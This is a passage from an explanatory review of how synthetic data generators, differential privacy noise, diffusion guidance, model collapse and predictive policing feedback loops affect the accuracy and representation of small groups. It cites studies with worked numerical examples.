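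MST, which can link columns only in a simple tree, nearly always copied group 1 less accurately when the groups were the same size but group 1 had a more complex pattern. AIM, which can represent the more complex pattern, showed no such gap when it ran without privacy noise.

The double disadvantage produced larger gaps, partly because two sources of error add up. A generator that is too simple for a small group also has to estimate that group's probabilities from few records. But AIM's gap also grew when the small group had the harder pattern, even though AIM had coped with that pattern when the groups were equal in size. Andrey and colleagues think that AIM chose links between columns that suited the majority, because a link that matters to only a tenth of the records does little to improve the overall fit. Their next experiment supports this. When they fitted a separate model to each group,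 the extra gap largely disappeared, leaving only the effect of sample size.

### One generator for everyone, or one per group

The team then used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. The records covered Black and white people in the five most populous states, with about ten white people for every Black person. Each generator learned from 80% of the records and produced 500,000 synthetic people.

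Every method copied Black people less accurately. The main measure was the total variation distance for each pair of columns, averaged over all pairs and multiplied by 100. AIM has a privacy setting, epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. With epsilon set to 10, this measure was 1.95 for white men and 8.22 for Black men. Training one generator per group and combining their output in the right proportions cut it to 1.41 for white men and 4.44 for Black men.

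The improvement depends on how many columns the comparison combines. The table gives AIM's distances at the same privacy setting for single columns, pairs, and combinations of three or four.

| Columns compared together | White men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, one model | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 3.86 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 8.22 | 4.44 |
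| 3 | 5.26 | 4.51 | 15.83 | 12.82 |
| 4 | 11.38 | 10.61 | 28.26 | 26.30 |

For Black men, separate models removed 86% of the error in single columns but only 7% of the error in combinations of four columns. They would help a user who needs only the share of Black men with a degree much more than someone studying income by age, education and occupation.

Some of the distance in the bottom rows would remain even with a perfect generator. The training data contain roughly 18,000 Black men, and the values in four columns can combine in so many ways that two random samples of this size would differ noticeably. But this sampling difference can't explain most of the 8.22 for pairs, because separate AIM models without privacy noise reached 2.98 for the same group.

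The team also trained classifiers to predict income and tested them on data from real people. With one generator for everyone, accuracy usually fell more for Black people than for white people, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than those in fidelity. With MST, for instance, accuracy fell more for white women than for Black men. Separate generators often made the results worse, including for Black men.

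| Generator | Distance, one model | Distance, separate models | AUROC points lost, one model | AUROC points lost, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, epsilon 10 | 8.22 | 4.44 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 14.05 | 6.83 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 100 | 14.31 | 6.90 | 2.18 | 3.41 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 3 links into a column | 11.15 | 3.91 | 6.14 | 8.26 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 4 links into a column | 10.06 | 4.01 | 4.02 | 1.94 |
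| MST, epsilon 10 | 16.05 | 7.80 | 8.05 | 15.91 |

With MST, separate models halved the distance for Black men but doubled the loss of accuracy. The average distance counts every pair of columns equally, while a classifier relies most on the relationships that predict income. Andrey and colleagues suspect that separate models miss some of these relationships, which a shared model can learn from everyone's records, but they didn't test this. Separate models helped with AIM, the best method overall, especially for Black women, whose loss fell from 1.27 points to 0.75. A developer should therefore test both designs on real members of the small group.

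### Privacy noise weighs more on a small group

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a generator releases. For any possible output,

P(output with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

where ε is epsilon. (Some methods also allow a tiny chance of failure.) At an epsilon of 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 11%. At 10, it can multiply the probability by about 22,000, which is a very loose guarantee.

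A common way to meet the limit is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution to every count. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. This is the same for every count, so the standard deviation is 0.7% of the count for a group of 2,000 and 71% for a group of 20. A generator also needs counts within each group, such as by age or diagnosis, and in a group of 20 many of these are 0 or 1.

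When Andrey and colleagues lowered epsilon from 10 to 1 for separate MST models in the census experiment, the distance for pairs of columns rose from 4.84 to 5.62 for white men and from 7.80 to 16.42 for Black men. Separate models lose the most accuracy because each must estimate shared patterns again from its own noisy counts.

Noise can also increase or decrease how many members of a group appear in the synthetic data, depending on the method. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, an early study by Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), tested three private generators on census, hospital and shopping data. As epsilon fell, PrivBayes made group sizes more equal (a "Robin Hood effect"), while PATE-GAN generally made them less equal (a "Matthew effect"). When one sex made up less than 10% of the census data, PATE-GAN produced almost no records of that sex, except at the smallest epsilon. DP-WGAN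 mostly kept the original shares until epsilon fell to 0.1, after which the shares looked random.

When noise pushes a count below zero, PrivBayes sets it to zero, which helps explain the Robin Hood effect. Suppose a large group of 2,000 and a small group of 20 are each spread over 100 categories, with noise at an epsilon of 0.1. In an empty category, the noisy count is negative half the time and becomes zero. Otherwise it averages 10, so each empty category gains about 5 imaginary people on average. The small group grows from 20 to about 510, while the large group grows only to about 2,070, so the small group's share rises from 1% to about 20%.

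Noise produced nearly all of those 510 people, so a larger share does not mean better data. Ganev and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on the smaller group, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk it. At an epsilon below 10, however, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's synthetic data were more accurate for both sexes than classifiers trained privately on the real data.

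Removing the noise, however, puts the privacy of small groups at risk. Bi and colleagues cite evidence that generators are more likely to memorise records from underrepresented groups, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out that a particular member of such a group was in the training data.

### How neural networks lose rare cases

Some neural generators leave a group out altogether. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates examples and learns only from the feedback of a second network, which judges them. Real examples from a small group rarely reach the second network, so the first seldom learns to produce that group (*Imperfect ImaGANation*, 2020). *Inclusive GAN* (2020) points out that training moves each generated image closer to some cluster of real images, but does not ensure that every cluster has a generated image near it.

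Researchers call it mode dropping when a generator leaves out a whole cluster of the data, such as a small group of people. If a generator omits a group that makes up 2% of the data but copies everyone else perfectly, the total variation distance between its output and the real data is only 0.02, out of a maximum of 1.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) examined networks trained on pictures of churches and bedrooms. The networks generated too few people and omitted large human figures entirely. A reviewer who looks only at the quality of the generated pictures would not notice these omissions.

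Generators do not always drop small groups. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) trained a GAN designed to ignore outliers, and it still generated men when they made up only 2% of the face photographs in its training data. This result does not show that the generated men's faces were as varied as real ones. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) describes mode dropping as still not fully understood.

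Variational autoencoders, which compress each record into a simpler code and generate new records from such codes, tend to fail differently. According to Bi and colleagues, a simple version can blend distinct groups together because it arranges all the codes around a single centre. One remedy is to use several centres.

### How guidance favours typical cases

Diffusion models can cover rare cases better, but a setting called guidance can undo this advantage. Guidance makes an image match its prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference between what the model produces with the prompt and without it. In an idealised form, it multiplies each image's probability by s^w, where s is a score for how well the image fits the prompt and w is the guidance scale.

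Suppose a model produces equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, and gives its images of women a score of 0.9 for "nurse" and its images of men 0.6. Raising the guidance scale, without retraining the model, lowers the share of men among the nurses it generates from 40% at a scale of 1 to about 16% at 4 and under 6% at 7.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured this effect by splitting the total bias into model bias, the gap between a group's target share and its share at a reference scale, and guidance bias, the further change when the user moves the scale. In a model of celebrity faces, changing the scale from 0 to 13 moved the share of women by 20.6 percentage points for smiling faces and 39.2 points for blond ones, towards whichever sex was already the majority. Training the scoring classifier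 to give both sexes similar scores cut these shifts to 3.5 and 12.4 points, with no overall loss of image quality.

Guidance does not always favour the majority. In FLUX.2, a text-to-image model, it strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of tests on mostly male occupations but only 40% of tests on mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues trace this to the model's output without a prompt, which leans female. Guidance pushes away from that output, and so towards men. When they shifted that output towards men, the imbalance shrank.

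Guidance also makes the members of a group more alike. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified model mathematically and found that guidance exaggerates distinctive features and concentrates the output around one point, the image the model would produce from zero noise. This concentration has a limit, so variety shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that guidance suppresses weaker clusters early in generation and reduces variation within a cluster near the end. Using less guidance at the start and end and more in the middle preserves more variety.

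Developers can also steer a model towards rare cases. The method in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) steers images away from the typical member of a class, though stronger steering makes them less realistic. The method in *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) generates images of people who rarely appear in ordinary sampling, such as elderly women in the military. When added to a classifier's training data, these images worked at least as well as images from rival methods, and fewer were needed.

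### The right number of patients, or the right patients

Two comparisons of health data generators show why a group's share and its fidelity need separate checks. Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, studied shares. They trained three GANs on MIMIC-III, a collection of US intensive care records in which 7.6% of patients are Black and 2.4% are Asian. Their measure, log disparity, is

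log(share of the group in the synthetic data ÷ share in the real data)

Zero means the group's real and synthetic shares match, and a negative value means the group is underrepresented. Under this measure, a group counts as adequately represented if its synthetic share is between 90% and about 111% of its real share, and highly underrepresented if it is below 80%. A group that falls from 2% of the real data to 1.5% of the synthetic data has 75% of its real share, so it is highly underrepresented.

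Their remedy, MedEqualizer, finds every combination of age, race and gender with fewer than 150 real records and adds synthetic ones until each combination has 150. Two filters reject records that look unrealistic. The generator is then retrained on the enlarged data.

| Generator | Highly underrepresented groups, before | After | Adequately represented groups, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
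| MedGAN | 25 | 12 | 31 | 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24 | 13 | 25 | 47 or 38 |
| CTGAN | 21 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The paper gives both figures for HealthGAN, and all three generators improved whichever one is used. But some imbalance is due to chance. If a perfect generator produced 20 members of a group on average, random variation alone would put the group outside the 80% to 125% range about a quarter of the time.

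A more serious limitation is that a synthetic group can have the right number of people but the wrong illnesses, as in the Synthea comparison. The extra records may make this more likely, because MedGAN and HealthGAN learn each small group only from its few real members. One of the filters also compares new records with the whole data set, so it could reject realistic patients from a group that differs from the majority.

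Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, measured shares and usefulness. They ran five generators 150 times each on 10,000 heart disease records and 1,879 diabetes records. The table shows the diabetes results, including the AUROC of a random forest, a standard type of classifier, tested on real patients. Training the classifier on real records gave an AUROC of 0.951.

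| Generator | Ethnic groups in an example data set | AUROC on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| BayesBoost | All present, some minorities nearly doubled | 0.947 |
| Variational autoencoder | At least one missing | 0.900 |
| DECAF, with its fairness edits switched off | One missing | 0.512 |
| CopulaGAN | All present, close to real shares | 0.503 |
| CTGAN | All present, close to real shares | 0.500 |

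The two GANs kept the ethnic groups in nearly the right proportions, but a classifier trained on their data did no better than guessing. The autoencoder left out the Asian patients in the example data set, yet a classifier trained on its data was useful and came closest to equalised odds between Asian patients and the others. One possible reason is that diabetes follows similar patterns across the groups in these records, so a model can learn about Asian patients from everyone else. Learning from other groups would not work for a disease that develops differently in the missing group.

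BayesBoost, which generates extra records for underrepresented groups, gave the most accurate classifiers but not the most equal ones. On the heart disease data, its equalised odds ratios ranged from about 0.5 for one ethnic group to 1.7 for another, where 1 means parity with Asian patients.

These rankings may not hold for other data. Alattal and colleagues left the neural generators at their default settings, and tuning might have improved the GANs' results. The heart disease records were themselves synthetic, so that part of the study measured how well one generator copies another's output. The diabetes test set had only about 376 patients across four ethnic groups, which makes the results for the smallest group especially uncertain.

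## What happens when generated data feed the next round

A generator's errors can build up when its output becomes training data for the next generator. Developers sometimes reuse output on purpose, by adding synthetic records to a small data set each time they retrain. They also do it by accident, when they collect web text and images that earlier models produced. Over several rounds, the output loses rare cases and then much of its variety, a decline known as model collapse.

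### Random drift and systematic loss

A group can disappear even if every generator copies its training data perfectly. Suppose a data set has 1,000 records, 5% of them from a minority group, and a generator draws 1,000 new ones. The number of minority records will vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their share is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

If each generator learns only from 1,000 records produced by the previous one, a minority group's share changes by chance. Starting from a share of 5%, a new set might contain 43 minority records instead of 50. The next generator then learns a share of 4.3%, and later rounds do not tend to return it to 5%. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of the share is about 2.2 percentage points. A group that reaches zero cannot return, so one group eventually makes up all the records. This takes about 400 rounds on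 average, or about 40 if each set has only 100 records. Because the expected share stays at 5% throughout, the minority has a 5% chance of being the remaining group and a 95% chance of disappearing.

Systematic loss is usually faster. If each generator produces 10% fewer minority records than its training data contain, the share falls from 5% to 4.5% after one round and 1.7% after ten. Mode dropping and quality filters can both cause this. Developers often keep only the synthetic records that most resemble their real data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this filtering speeds up collapse when the real data are incomplete, because it removes rare cases that are missing from those data. A single hospital's data may be incomplete in this way. Filtering against a reference built from several institutions' data reduced the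 loss of variety.

Adding fresh real records in every round helps with both problems, but not equally. The table continues the example, with 5% of the fresh records coming from the minority group.

| Fresh real records per round | Minority share with drift only | Minority share with 10% loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ends at 0% or 100% | Falls to 0% |
| 10% | Varies around 5%, standard deviation 1.6 points | Settles near 2.6% |
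| 50% | Varies around 5%, standard deviation 0.8 points | Settles near 4.5% |

Fresh real data keep drift within bounds. When a generator systematically underproduces a group, fresh data also keep that group's share from falling to zero, but the share stays too low until someone fixes the generator.

### Chains of classifiers and generators

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran such loops for up to 40 rounds. In one set-up, a fixed generator supplied the images and each classifier was trained on the previous one's labels. In the other, the generators were retrained too, each on the previous one's images. The data sets were ColoredMNIST and ColoredSVHN, which are pictures of digits in which colour stood in for group membership, and CelebA and FairFace, which are photographs of faces.

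Accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds when only the labels were passed on. For ColoredSVHN, the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds each grew by about 0.2. Passing on the images did more damage. The images stopped being useful for training after about 15 rounds for ColoredMNIST, 5 for ColoredSVHN and 1 to 5 for the faces. In CelebA, where the groups were men and women, the minority group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to 0%.

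Minority groups did not always shrink, however. The FairFace images deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced, and the ColoredMNIST digits merged into something like an 8 while the mix of colours changed little.

A developer who scores each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original data could miss the decline. When Wyllie's team scored classifiers this way, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness was nearly perfect.

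The team also tested a corrective sampling method called STAR. For each training batch, it draws a pool of candidates 25% or 33% larger than the batch and tries to pick equal numbers from every combination of group and label. If a combination has too few candidates, STAR fills the gap at random from the rest of the pool. When only labels were passed on, STAR made classifiers fairer on three of the four data sets. It failed on FairFace because the generator produced too few adequate images of people who were not white for STAR to select from. STAR may also select the same few minority examples repeatedly, which exposes them to more copying errors.

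Training on half real and half synthetic data greatly slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that the fully synthetic chains were a worst case because each model trained only on the previous model's output.

### When bias does not grow

Developers more often keep their original data and add to it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this with image classifiers in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. They ran up to ten rounds and kept up to three batches of generated images alongside the originals. Their subgroups were colours of digits or kinds of object, not groups of people.

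On coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate and the gaps between subgroups narrowed slightly, even when the original colours were unevenly distributed. Accuracy on the worst-served subgroups rose in some models and fell in others. On CIFAR-20/100, a collection of small photographs, one classifier's accuracy fell by up to 20%, but gaps in true positive rates narrowed in all the models trained from scratch. Models that started from pretrained weights became less fair more often.

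The results show that bias need not grow in every loop, although some gaps narrowed while accuracy fell. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that each round multiplies bias by a factor that can be above or below 1, depending on the data, the classifier, image quality and how strongly the generator favours common cases. This is a conjecture, and they did not estimate the factor.

Language models can show both patterns. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies it had written. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples. The researchers then asked the model to identify the occupations in real biographies. Their gap score averages the squared differences between men's and women's true positive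 rates across 28 occupations. The knowledge test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | Knowledge test | Gap, new biographies | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real biographies only) | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

In both versions the gap grew in the first round, before the knowledge score had fallen much. With new biographies it later shrank again, but by then the model was guessing on the knowledge test. With continued biographies, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This improvement was misleading because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, which the model had largely written. The study covers one small model and one data set, so the size of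 the effect may not carry over to larger models.

### How much fresh real data is enough

The effect of training on generated data depends partly on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them. *Position* (2025) points out that replacement removes all the original real data after one round. If data accumulate instead, the share of real data shrinks gradually, and the model's error will probably not grow without limit.

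Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for a simple case. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from all the data so far, without knowing which records are real. Each round adds a new batch. The estimates converge on the truth if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

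Any fixed share of real data above zero, even 1%, is enough to prevent collapse, but convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. If batches are equal in size and 90% synthetic, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data are real. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that giving real records enough extra weight also prevents collapse, but this requires knowing which records are real.

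These guarantees do not establish what happens to minority groups, because a single bell curve has no separate groups that could disappear, and Turgeman and Tirer's generator has no lasting tendency to leave anything out.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied a rare group directly, using pictures of T-shirts and bags. Bags made up 20% of the real images. In each of six rounds, they trained a new generator on 128 images, some real and the rest from the previous generator. They counted a run as a failure if the final generator's share of typical bags was less than half the share in the real data. In some runs they also added noise to the generated images' internal codes.

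| Real images out of 128 | Noise added | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% |

So 72 real images were fairly safe in one loop but inadequate in another. Rarer groups were at greater risk. In 16 settings, bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real data, and 16 to 76 of the images were real. More than 20% of runs failed in 15 of those settings. The training sets were tiny, though. With 72 real images and 5% bags, a round included only three or four real bags on average.

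Counting the group's members can hide the loss. With 72 real images and added noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had altered some T-shirt images so that the classifier labelled them as bags, and had made real-looking bags less typical.

### When predictions decide where data are gathered

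A feedback loop can also form without synthetic data. If police patrol where a model predicts crime, they find more crime there, and the records of that crime train the next model.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police records were concentrated in largely non-white, low-income areas. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

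That disparity came from label bias in the records, before any feedback. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The targeted areas then made up a growing share of the crime the algorithm predicted.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The objection also does not affect the feedback result, which depends on the assumption that extra patrols lead to extra records, not on the estimates of drug use. The 20% figure was chosen for the simulation rather than measured.

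Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically using an urn with balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. If both areas start with the same number of balls, only 10/21, or 47.6%, of newly added balls are for A. A's share falls, so the officer visits A less often and adds still fewer balls for it. In the long run all patrols go to B, though B should get only 52%. If both areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, rather than at 50/50.

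Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas every day. The figures in the table come from the paper's formula, on the assumption that reports follow the true crime rates.

| Crime rates in A and B | Correct share of patrols for B | Officers' discoveries only | Discoveries and reports weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

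Ensign's team also simulated patrols in pairs of Oakland areas. In one pair, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model, when updated only with crimes that patrols discovered, moved towards sending it 100%. The results from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely between runs.

Their correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, 20% of visits to each find crime, and A gets 90 of 100 visits. Police record 18 incidents in A and 2 in B. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves an average of 1.8 in each, which matches their equal crime. With this correction, both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm moved towards the correct shares, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

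The urn model produces runaway behaviour only when crime rates differ between areas, the data come only from places police visit, and nothing adjusts for how often they go. The model also assumes that patrols do not reduce crime. If patrols deterred enough crime, police would discover less of it in heavily patrolled areas and the feedback loop would weaken.

The correction works only if officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If two areas have equal crime but a visit detects 90% of it in one and 60% in the other, the corrected system still sends 60% of patrols to the first. Residents' reports can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime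 rates.

Field evidence is limited. A randomised trial that Semsar and colleagues review found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time, and the analysts' choices may also have been biased.

A simulation of Baltimore suggests that feedback also affects older methods such as hot-spots policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average than hot-spots policing, but its bias grew faster. In some cases it sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

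## Why models do worse on groups that are rare in training

Training usually minimises a model's average error over all the records, so a group with few records has little influence on the result. Models often do worse on such groups, but in some datasets a group's share of the training set makes almost no difference to how well the model does on it. Extra records, real or generated, help with only some causes of poor performance.

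### What training rewards

The average error is a weighted sum, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, take as their starting point:

average error = Σ (group's share) × (average error in that group)

A model with only one number to choose shows the consequence. It must predict the same value, θ, for everyone, but the best value is 0 for group A, which has 90% of the records, and 1 for group B, which has 10%. Training with squared error minimises

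0.9 × θ² + 0.1 × (1 − θ)²

and the minimum is at θ = 0.1. The table compares this result with two alternatives.

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, groups weighted by share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| One number, groups weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One number for each group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

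Weighting the groups equally closes the gap in error between them, but it makes group A's error 25 times as large and nearly triples the average error. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not help, because the best single number would still be 0.1. The model does badly on group B because it cannot tell the groups apart, and if it could, reducing one group's error would not have to increase the other's.

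A model with a separate number for each group has a different weakness, because it must estimate B's number from B's records alone. If individual values scatter around each group's best value with a standard deviation of 1, the average of n records has an expected squared error of 1/n. With 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, that error is about 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B. With this model, adding records from group B would reduce B's error.

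### Which causes more data can cure

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts:

error in a group = noise + bias + variance

The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of the differences in these parts. Variance corresponds to a generator's estimation error and bias to its approximation error, so "bias" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere.

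| Part | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few records, so the model depends on which people happened to be in the sample | More records from the group |
| Bias | A form of model that suits another group better | A more flexible model, or one that can tell the groups apart |
| Noise | Records that do not contain enough information to predict the outcome | New measurements, such as an extra blood test |

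Noise can differ greatly between groups. Imagine a blood test that separates group A into people with a 5% risk of illness and people with a 95% risk. The best possible model misclassifies 5% of them. Nobody in group B has had the test. Half of them are ill, and nothing else in their records separates the sick from the healthy, so the best possible model misclassifies 50% of them. Adding a million more untested people from group B to the training data would not change that. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising the expected errors requires either more information or a model that is less accurate than it could have been.

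This analysis treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it does not detect label bias.

To estimate how much extra data would help, a developer can train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error in a group ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. The second, δ, is the error that more records of the same kind cannot remove.

Chen and colleagues used US census records to train a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap by 40%. From this trend, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning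 men. This may be because the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories would help more than records from more people.

The same study shows that a model isn't always most accurate for the largest group. Men made up about two-thirds of the census records, but the model's overall error rate was higher for men than for women, apparently because men's incomes were harder to predict. The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients were 71% of the total, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

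### How many records a small group should have

In an early study, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on chest X-rays while varying the proportions of men and women in the training set. The classifiers were less accurate at diagnosing whichever sex was underrepresented.

Rolf and colleagues studied the question more generally. They call a group's share of the training set its allocation, and ask which allocation gives the lowest average error across the population. Their model of the error in group g is

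error in g ≈ σ² × (records from g)^(−p) + τ² × (all records)^(−q) + δ

where σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The first term is what the model can learn only from members of the group, and the second is what it can learn from anyone. If σ is the same for every group, the best allocation gives each group a share proportional to

(share of the population)^(1/(p+1))

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with p = 1, the best share is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. The table applies this to the earlier example, where the error is 1/n and there are 1,000 records.

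| Training set | Error in A | Error in B | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 750 from A, 250 from B | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 |

Overrepresenting the minority lowers the average error as well as the minority's own error. Additional records have diminishing returns, so the 150 records that move to group B reduce error far more there than they would in group A, which already has plenty. A developer who cares only about average accuracy therefore still has a reason to collect extra records from small groups. The result does not hold if the small group is much easier to learn than the large one, and the allocation makes no difference if σ is zero for everyone.

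Rolf and colleagues tested the theory on five data sets, keeping the size of the training set fixed while varying its mix. For skin lesion images, the average error rose sharply when people aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set. Images of these older patients helped the model diagnose younger ones, but images of younger patients helped little with diagnosing older ones. In all five data sets, the average error changed little across a wide middle range of mixes, while the errors in each group changed much more. A developer can therefore often reduce the error for the worse-off group with almost no increase in the average error.

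Giving a small group's records more weight is easier than collecting more records, but less effective than having enough of them. Ten records with a weight of 10 count as much as 100, but they still describe only ten people, and the weight magnifies whatever is unusual about them. In these experiments, reweighting helped most when a group's share was very small. It made little difference on two of the data sets and increased the error on a third.

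Estimating the best mix of groups from a small pilot is also uncertain. The researchers used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to estimate which mix would minimise the error in the genre with the higher error. On average, the estimated mix worked better than equal numbers or population shares. But for a set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

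### When a group's share hardly matters

Newer experiments have weakened the assumption that a rare group always needs more data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which a model's accuracy on women's medical images stayed flat or fell as the share of women in the training set rose. To find out when this happens, they trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then retrained each model's final layer on 11 datasets of equal size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% across the datasets.

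A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its retraining set contained only older patients or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining set had none from that source. Rarity did not predict which groups would benefit from having more examples in the retraining set. Patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays were less than 20% of the original training data, but adding more of these patients did not reduce the model's errors for the group. Groups on which the model initially did badly did not reliably benefit either.

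A better predictor was how differently the model represents the groups internally. Before making its decision, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. Alloula and colleagues took people with the same diagnosis and measured the total variation distance between the two groups' lists. If that distance is at most ε, and the network still computes the lists in the same way, then changing the mix of groups in the retraining set can change a group's accuracy by at most

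2ε + (change in overall accuracy)

For example, if the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, accuracy for either group can change by at most 5 points. Intuitively, if sick women's X-rays look like sick men's to the model, it can learn to diagnose women from men's X-rays.

The team then used the distance to predict how balancing the retraining data would affect two large X-ray models, each trained on more than a million images. Groups defined by the type of image were further apart than groups defined by age, ethnicity or sex. As predicted, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points.

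These results conflict with the earlier X-ray experiment less than they seem to. Most of the tests retrained only a model's last layer, which limits how much the model can change. When the team trained whole models, the effects were up to ten times as large, though distance still predicted them. The groups were also broad, so although the team found that the balance between white and non-white patients does not matter, it could still matter for one particular ethnic group.

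A model can also do badly on a group for reasons other than the group's share of the training data. If the group's records are noisy, the model will do badly whether they make up 5% of the data or 50%. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised people.

### Duplicating, interpolating and generating records

Developers who cannot collect more records from a small group usually oversample it, which means they add artificial records. The simplest method is to copy existing records. Adding nine copies of each one has the same effect on the average error as giving it a weight of 10.

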